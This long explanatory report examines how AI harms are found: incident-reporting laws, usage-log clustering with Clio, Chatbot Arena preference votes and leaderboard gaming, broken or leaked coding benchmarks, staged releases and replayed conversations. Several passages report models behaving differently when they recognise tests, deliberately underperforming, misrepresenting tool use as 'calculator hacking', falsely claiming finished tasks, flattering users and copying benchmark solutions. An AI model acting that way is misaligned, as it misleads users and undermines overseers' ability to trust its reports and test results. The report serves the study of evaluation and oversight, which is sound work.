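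The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that it classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty, according to the National Law Review. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report them. A parent's account of a hospital stay could reach the AI Office this way, but usually only if the developer recognised the case as serious and passed it on.

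The California and New York laws cover rarer events. Both apply to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. Such deception counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine puts it in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

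Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as help with making a biological weapon. One child's overdose falls far below that threshold. Ten thousand separate overdoses probably wouldn't meet it either, because they are not a single incident. The GPT-4o update that encouraged people to stop taking their medication probably wouldn't have met it either.

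New York's reporting channel for the public is correspondingly narrow. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The statute does not require the model version or the conversation, though the office that runs the channel could ask for them. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Its yearly report will combine anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, so it can omit any public report it did not review. Individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Outsiders will therefore learn roughly what kinds of incident occurred across the industry, but probably not how any one model behaves.

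### Frequent harms and unfamiliar ones

A severity threshold saves investigators' time but excludes harms that are small and common. Suppose an AI scribe writes clumsy notes, and a doctor needs two minutes to correct each one. Over the 50,123 consultations in the hospital study of Abridge, that would take about 1,670 hours of doctors' time without producing a reportable event. Flaw reports might also omit this harm, because an expert looking for dangerous errors has little reason to document tedious ones.

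Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that restricting compulsory reports to a narrow set of events could draw scarce resources towards more speculative harms, and they say this should not diminish the importance of existing ones such as bias. Their voluntary channel for users would catch some of what the compulsory one leaves out, if the agency has enough staff to read the reports. They also note that people can report only the events they recognise. Counts of developers' reports, like counts of the public's, are hard to interpret without usage figures, although a developer could supply these from its own records.

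Whether a problem is noticed depends partly on who is looking. An engineer may see nothing wrong with a reply that uses the wrong form of address for a Korean grandmother, or with benefits advice that would cause a disabled claimant to lose her housing. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. In aviation, a study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources.

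The emergency department study is the better evidence for asking the public for reports, because the aviation figures mainly show that one group of professionals can add to another's reports. A bird strike is also easier to recognise than a misleading answer. Even so, both studies suggest that an office will miss some cases if it hears only from the best-informed reporters.

Opening the channel to everyone would bring in many vague or mistaken reports, and the office could not investigate them all. It could group them and give the most worrying groups to experts. If forty parents complained about a model's answers on liquid medicines, a pharmacist could vary the drug, the units and the wording until the error appeared reliably, then send the developer a flaw report with the questions attached so that its engineers could test them. Neither American law requires a state office to group reports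 and pass them to experts.

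## The case for usage logs and preference votes

Even an office that grouped every report and sent each group to an expert would learn only about problems that somebody had noticed and been bothered by. A parent who gives a child ten millilitres of medicine instead of five, and sees only that the child sleeps longer than usual, has no reason to report anything. Some companies and researchers therefore look for evidence that does not depend on complaints. A developer can analyse the conversations of all its users, or a website can show people two answers and ask which they prefer.

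### Harms that nobody reports

Unlike the parent, who does not know about the mistake, other people know exactly what the model told them and like it. A man who asks whether his business plan is sound may be delighted to hear that it is brilliant. If he presses the thumbs-up button, the developer may count the flattery as a success. If he loses his savings a year later, he may well blame the market rather than the model.

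Sometimes a model's output benefits the user but harms other people. Anthropic once found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were part of a coordinated attempt to produce spam. The account owners had no reason to report it, and anyone who saw the spam would not have known which model generated it.

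When contented users don't complain, a developer can put its priorities in the wrong order. Suppose a bug deletes the work of 1,000 users and half of them complain, while an update that makes the model flatter users misleads a million people and one in 100,000 complains. The developer receives 500 complaints about the bug and ten about the flattery. A shorter form or a payment for reports might bring in users who were too busy to write, but not those who were content.

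This argument supports logs more strongly than votes, because a contented user may vote for the flattering answer, while logs include the conversation whatever the user thinks of it.

### How Clio groups conversations

Developers hold the logs, but people send millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many contain private information. Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to do most of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system turns a sample of conversations into a map of what people use the model for.

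A model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The parent's conversation might become "asks how much liquid medicine to give a child". Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves every centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

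Claude then looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short description. Because a large sample can produce thousands of groups, Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. An analyst could start with health questions, open the group on children's medicine and colour the map by how often Claude refused to answer. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 model-written conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy could be lower on real conversations, which are probably less tidy and may move between unrelated topics.

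Clio protects privacy partly by discarding any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Another model grades each remaining group's description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes those that reveal too much. Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final descriptions. But the minimum group size could also hide a serious problem. If 30 parents of children with a rare metabolic disease all received the wrong dose, a minimum of 50 would remove them from the results.

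Anthropic switches off the size limit and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It can trace the results of those runs to individual accounts, and a few authorised employees may read conversations that Clio flagged. This is how the company found the accounts producing spam. It also ran Clio after letting Claude operate a computer in October 2024, because it did not expect its testers to have thought of every risk.

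Some of the mistakes Clio uncovered were in Anthropic's safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was and compared the ratings with what the filters had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the filters often flagged harmless requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A job applicant may never learn that a filter flagged her conversation, and someone who gets a forbidden translation is unlikely to report it. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, however, so it would miss any error that Claude and the filters share.

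Tamkin and colleagues regard Clio's results as leads for further investigation. Clio cannot prove that a problem is absent, and it is poor at finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It also covers only the conversation, so it can't show whether the parent gave the dose. The published usage figures leave out business customers, so they don't cover a hospital that has built Claude into its own software.

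### From topics to error rates

Data on what people talk about do not measure how often they come to harm. In a 2025 OpenAI study, Chatterji and colleagues reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) quote that figure in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* and argue that frequency of use alone gives an incomplete picture of impact.

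A small share of messages can be a large number, since 1.9% of a billion is 19 million. The share also doesn't show how many people sent those messages. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each in a week, and 190 of the 10,000 messages are about loneliness. Those 190 could come from two people who each sent 95, or from 95 people who each sent two. A developer worried about dependence on the chatbot would want to know which, and could find out by counting the accounts that sent them. The developer still wouldn't know whether the conversations had helped.

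Measuring harm requires judging the answers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers had a language model examine transcripts of AI agents writing software, without relying on user complaints. For each kind of misbehaviour, the model followed a written procedure to decide whether it had occurred, whether the decision was a close one and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if, for example, the agent had done something destructive that was hard to undo.

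A developer could similarly check medical answers against a pharmacist's dosing table. But when errors are rare, even a good judge produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers about children's medicine contain a wrong dose. A judge that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers will flag 900 real errors and 1,980 correct answers. Fewer than a third of its flags are right, and a developer that counted every flag as an error would estimate an error rate of 2.9% instead of 1%.

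The developer could have a pharmacist check a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the rest, then use the results to correct the estimate and learn what kinds of error the judge misses. Outsiders can't repeat this unless the developer shares the conversations. Still, it gives an error rate that includes people who never noticed anything wrong, which no number of complaints can provide.

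### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Preference votes don't require access to a developer's logs. The best-known collection comes from LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and changed its name to Arena in early 2026.

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models that the site has chosen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four buttons below the answers that let the visitor prefer either one, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation should not affect the result.

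Comparisons also deal with a weakness of complaints. The same paper argues that people judge AI by rising standards. If so, complaints about a model could increase while the model stays the same. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers on the same day, so stricter standards apply to both.

Most voters are not experts in the subject they ask about. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 240,000 votes and found that voters' choices agreed well with those of expert raters. That is reassuring about ordinary questions, but voters can agree well with experts overall and still judge poorly on the few prompts where the better-written answer gives the wrong dose of a drug.

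The project is now a large business that needs revenue from companies it ranks. It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

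### Turning votes into scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's percentage of wins, but that would reward weak opponents. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against poor models may be worse than one that wins 50% against the best. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

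probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

The 400 comes from Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of its comparisons with B. A computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

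The method can compare two models that users have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of the time. But this assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If A beats B because it writes better code, B beats C because it is better on medicine, and C beats A because it writes better poems, no set of scores fits all three results.

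Voters may also reward the way an answer looks. If two models are equally accurate but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of the votes, it would lead by about 35 points. An analyst can correct for this by adding a term to the formula for the difference in length and estimating its effect across all models. The term then accounts for the 35 points, and the two models are rated equally.

Correcting for style can also discount useful content. An answer about a painkiller may be longer because it warns people with kidney disease, and voters may prefer it for that reason. The same correction also doesn't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its operators found in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers from search tools than on ordinary chat, so they returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search while they studied the difference.

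In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from conversations that had started with a single model and then turned into a comparison. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so it added a term for each bias. The new votes bring in longer and harder prompts. This partly answers an objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers, rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences.

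Dishonest votes are a different problem, because the people who cast them are trying to change the result. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 honest comparisons and someone adds 100 false wins. Its win rate rises from 50% to 51.6%, which is worth about 11 points. That could move it up a place or two where scores are close, but would make little difference to a model far ahead of its rivals. Since September 2025 the operators have removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. They also filter out votes from conversations in which a model has revealed its identity, but neither filter can catch a dishonest voter who behaves like everyone else.

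### The dispute over private testing

A company can improve its position on the leaderboard without dishonest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model on the site under anonymous labels and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private versions on the site between January and March 2025, and the paper found none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

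Picking the best-scoring of many versions raises the reported score even if all the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. If 27 identical models each have a score with a typical error of 10 points, the luckiest will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

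Arena's operators replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one benefits from this noise. Estimates of the benefit vary. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers had chosen. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

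New votes remove the effect of luck, but not a real difference in how much voters like the models. Suppose a company tests two versions of a health assistant that give the same doses, but one also praises the parent for being so careful. If voters prefer the praise, the company will release that version and it will keep its lead in later votes. Arena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best models, but that depends on whether the model voters prefer is also the most useful. When they prefer it for its flattery, there is reason to doubt that it is.

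Llama 4 had already raised this problem, because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tested on the site was, in the operators' words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the publicly downloadable version to the site and changed their rules. They later answered *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that they publish only the score of the released model. Willison was disappointed that they had not addressed the point he found most interesting. He argued that letting companies test dozens of versions and withhold every score but the best encourages them to game the site and hides evidence of how well they are doing at building useful models.

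Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Each appearance gives a company another real prompt to learn from. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

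Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%. Neither total changes the finding that two companies received about 40% of the data. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often make several of them.

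Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data to see how much data from the site helped. When the site's share of the mixture rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not establish a gain among human voters. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with scores on the site, but that figure comes from comparing many models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company can train a model to suit the site's voters, but weaker evidence of how many places the model would gain in the ranking.

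### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, a model that its developer tested privately has carried a "preliminary" label after release until enough new votes arrive, which deals with scores that were high by luck. The operators also keep a public list of the models they have retired from comparisons. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that almost disappeared from the site without notice, at a time when the official list contained 47.

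The rule for choosing models has changed too. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, models with higher scores appeared more often, as did models with more uncertain scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, gives every public model a "typically uniform" chance of being chosen, but allows adjustments for the user experience.

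Companies may still test several unreleased versions at once. Arena gives them the results privately, shares conversation data with them and then removes the versions from the site. It has not adopted the main recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every score permanently. But once a test of a public model has begun, it can't be stopped, and Arena will publish the score.

### What went wrong, and what the user minded

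The reforms make the ranking fairer to developers but no more informative about a particular error. Dai and colleagues object that a ranking is too coarse to guide repairs. This objection became somewhat weaker in November 2025, when the operators added separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare. An engineer can now learn from a model's score that it does badly on medical prompts, but not whether voters disliked its doses, its warnings or its tone.

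Logs have the opposite gap, because they contain the whole answer but often no sign of what the user thought of it. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, that tries to infer users' opinions from signals such as whether they download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Users may be satisfied with an agent that falsely claims to have finished, so this index covers some of the harm that votes and complaints miss.

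Inferring what users minded is harder. One of the agent signals originally measured how often a model fixed its mistakes after users corrected it. Suppose a careless model makes 100 mistakes and fixes 80, while a careful one makes ten and fixes seven. The careless model scores higher, 80% to 70%, even though it leaves 20 mistakes unfixed and the other leaves only three. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to also give models credit for getting things right the first time.

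Even a well-designed signal depends on the user doing something that the log records. A parent who reads a medicine dose and closes the app may have believed it, checked the bottle or phoned a pharmacist in alarm, and the log looks the same in each case. The developer could ask her what happened, but would then be relying on a user's report.

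## The case for testing before release

Complaints and usage logs exist only after people have used the model. If it gave a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, the parent may already have followed its advice. In a test, nobody takes the medicine, and the developer can correct the error before release.

Testers also know how many questions they asked. If an assistant gets 20 of 1,000 questions about children's doses wrong, its error rate on those questions is 2%, and nobody has to guess how many people used the product or how many of them complained. A test with no errors is also evidence that the error rate is below a particular figure, which can't be calculated from an absence of complaints. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 correct answers in a row would occur only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower than that.

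Testers can compare a model with its predecessor by giving both the same test. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The exercise requires a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Users' complaints would probably not have revealed this change, since few people complain when a model gets better at hacking.

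Testers can also run a model with its usual safeguards switched off, as Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. These tests show what a criminal could do with the model after getting around its filters, a use that ordinary users never see.

### Harms that nobody can report in time

The argument for testing is strongest when a single failure would be a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability qualifies for the closest tracking only if it creates a risk of severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

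The framework sets two thresholds for each such capability. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development as well. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, High includes automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

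User reports are a poor defence against catastrophic misuse. The people who know about the misuse are the ones committing it, and there may be no second case to combine with the first. When the vaccine office recommended pausing RotaShield after 15 infants fell ill, most children had not yet received the vaccine, so the pause could still protect them. If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, the first report might come only after an outbreak had begun, when changing the model could not stop it.

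Testing can reveal a dangerous capability before reports do, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models High. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It reached that conclusion before the public release. Reports could have revealed this only after attacks on real systems, and only if the victims had worked out which model the attackers used.

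*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that people would probably notice small-scale misuse of a model before large-scale misuse. A company that runs the model on its own servers could then withdraw it. This is plausible for a gang that uses a model to rob one small business after another, but less reassuring for an attack that is large from the start. Withdrawal is also not an option for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

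The commentary also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague, and notes that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A test only for automation would miss this. Testing can also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in 2026, models under test harmed outside organisations before any user could have reported a fault, so those affected by a model may include none of its users.

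### Broken questions and leaked answers

Fixed tests can give wrong results even when testers run them carefully. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models write software. In each of its 500 tasks, the model must fix a real problem in a public software project. It passes only if its code satisfies two sets of hidden checks, one confirming that the problem is gone and the other that nothing else has broken. OpenAI built the test in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding those with faults.

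The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified still had many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden checks required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description didn't include that name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

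OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. A developer that saw progress slowing might have thought models were reaching their limits, when few fair tasks were left for them to solve.

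The answers had also leaked into training data. The tasks come from public code, which developers train models on, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recall details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a setting that wasn't in the task but appears in the software's later release notes.

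OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged tasks as closely.

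Scores on this test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the test. Some broken tasks have such lax checks that an incomplete fix passes. A model could pass others by remembering or finding the original code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

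Such a rapid rise in scores also makes a test less useful for comparing models, which researchers call saturation. When 30% of the tasks are faulty and every leading model scores about 80%, a two-point gap between models may reflect the faults more than the models' abilities. Still, OpenAI could find and count the faulty tasks because it could examine every task.

A safety test can measure the wrong thing even when its questions have no flaws. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* and Ryan both describe. Many tests count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that refused to discuss suicide at all would score well on such a test, but it would not tell a person in crisis where to get help. Anthropic also warned that results can change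 with the order of the answer options.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests, just as a driver who knows where the speed cameras are may drive well only in front of them. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. They used the answers to score how much each transcript resembled a test. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test outscored a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from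 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The models' apparent ability to tell tests from real use may partly be an ability to recognise writing styles. In one experiment, all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The questions also prompted the models to think about tests, which they might not do otherwise.

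A study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found a wider gap. When asked to classify its own transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

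Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings so that it less often mentioned being tested. In some cases the altered model was more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

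The possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested casts more doubt on some tests than on others. A model that confuses milligrams with millilitres will probably do so whether or not it recognises the test, so a dosing test should still catch the error. A test of whether a model deceives its user is much easier to spoil, as is a test for dangerous capabilities if the model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's framework recommends assuming the worst plausible score when testers suspect that a model is deliberately doing badly.

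### New questions and longer conversations

The simplest way to ensure that a model hasn't trained on a test's answers is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI cites its GDPval test, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. Human graders can also accept a correct solution that an automatic check would reject because of a function's name.

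Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If last year's model scored 75% on the old set and this year's scores 70% on the new one, the testers have to run last year's model on the new set to learn which is better. A model can also still identify a private test as a test. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private sets as tests.

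Anthropic recommends longer simulated conversations because people often extract harmful information gradually. A second model could play a parent who insists on a mistaken body weight for fifty messages. This might reveal an error that no single question would, but someone has to think of the scenario first. A scripted conversation may also still look like a test.

Realism can also conflict with safety. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access and began monitoring the web-search tests that still needed that access. These precautions are sensible, but offline tests can't show whether a health assistant would repeat a wrong dose from an outdated web page.

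### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also let people use a model before they finish evaluating it, if the first group is small. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

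The last stage can itself be gradual. On November 5, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI had also sent the software's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. Starting with vetted customers gives defenders time to fix such flaws before less careful people have the same tool.

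Staged release reduces the damage from faults that the tests missed, because fewer people encounter them. It also lets real users try the model on tasks that testers didn't script. But those users differ from the public. A security engineer, for example, will notice a faulty exploit but has no reason to ask how much medicine to give a toddler.

A small group may also miss a rare fault. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing. At ten million conversations a day, it would appear about a hundred times daily. Even if the fault appears in the early group, somebody there has to notice and report it, unless the developer checks the logs for it. A staged release therefore works better with a good reporting system.

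Independent testers can examine a model before its release. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to overlook an inconvenient result, though a model may recognise the outsiders' tests as easily as the developer's own.

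### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests realistic is to reuse what people have already typed. In 2026 Williams and colleagues described how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The company takes recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rate it finds, say, ten in 100,000, is the forecast for the released model. After release, the same grader examines real conversations to check the forecast.

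OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error of its forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate of a misbehaviour was ten in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted only seven.

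For GPT-5.4, the replays were only slightly better than a much cruder forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. They are therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The researchers fixed the forecasts before they looked at the results, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

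The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, which engineers can probably reduce. But when the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, their automated audit detected it. The audit would have alerted OpenAI before that release, even though nobody had thought to test for this behaviour.

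Replays also largely remove the clues a model could use to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Replays are much less useful for detecting rare disasters. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends keeping red-teaming and targeted tests for such risks. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a feature that did not exist at the time.

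The sample also misses some current uses, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. It would not include a hospital's scribe, or a parent's conversation about an uploaded medicine leaflet.

Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI suspects that people who volunteered their chats shared fewer sensitive ones. An outside group could still use WildChat for a rough check on a developer's claims.

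A grader that misses some kind of failure in the replays will also miss it in real conversations after release, so the forecast can look accurate when the grader is at fault. The 20 categories cover forbidden content and misconduct by the model, so they exclude an honest mistake about a child's medicine dose. Replays of GPT-4o's April 2025 update would probably have contained the flattery that OpenAI's tests missed, but someone would still have had to recognise it as a fault.

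## What users noticed that tests had missed

A few people at OpenAI sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o's April 2025 update before its release. The company released it anyway, and users identified the fault within a weekend. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of this fault and several later ones, so outsiders can compare the test results with users' reports.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

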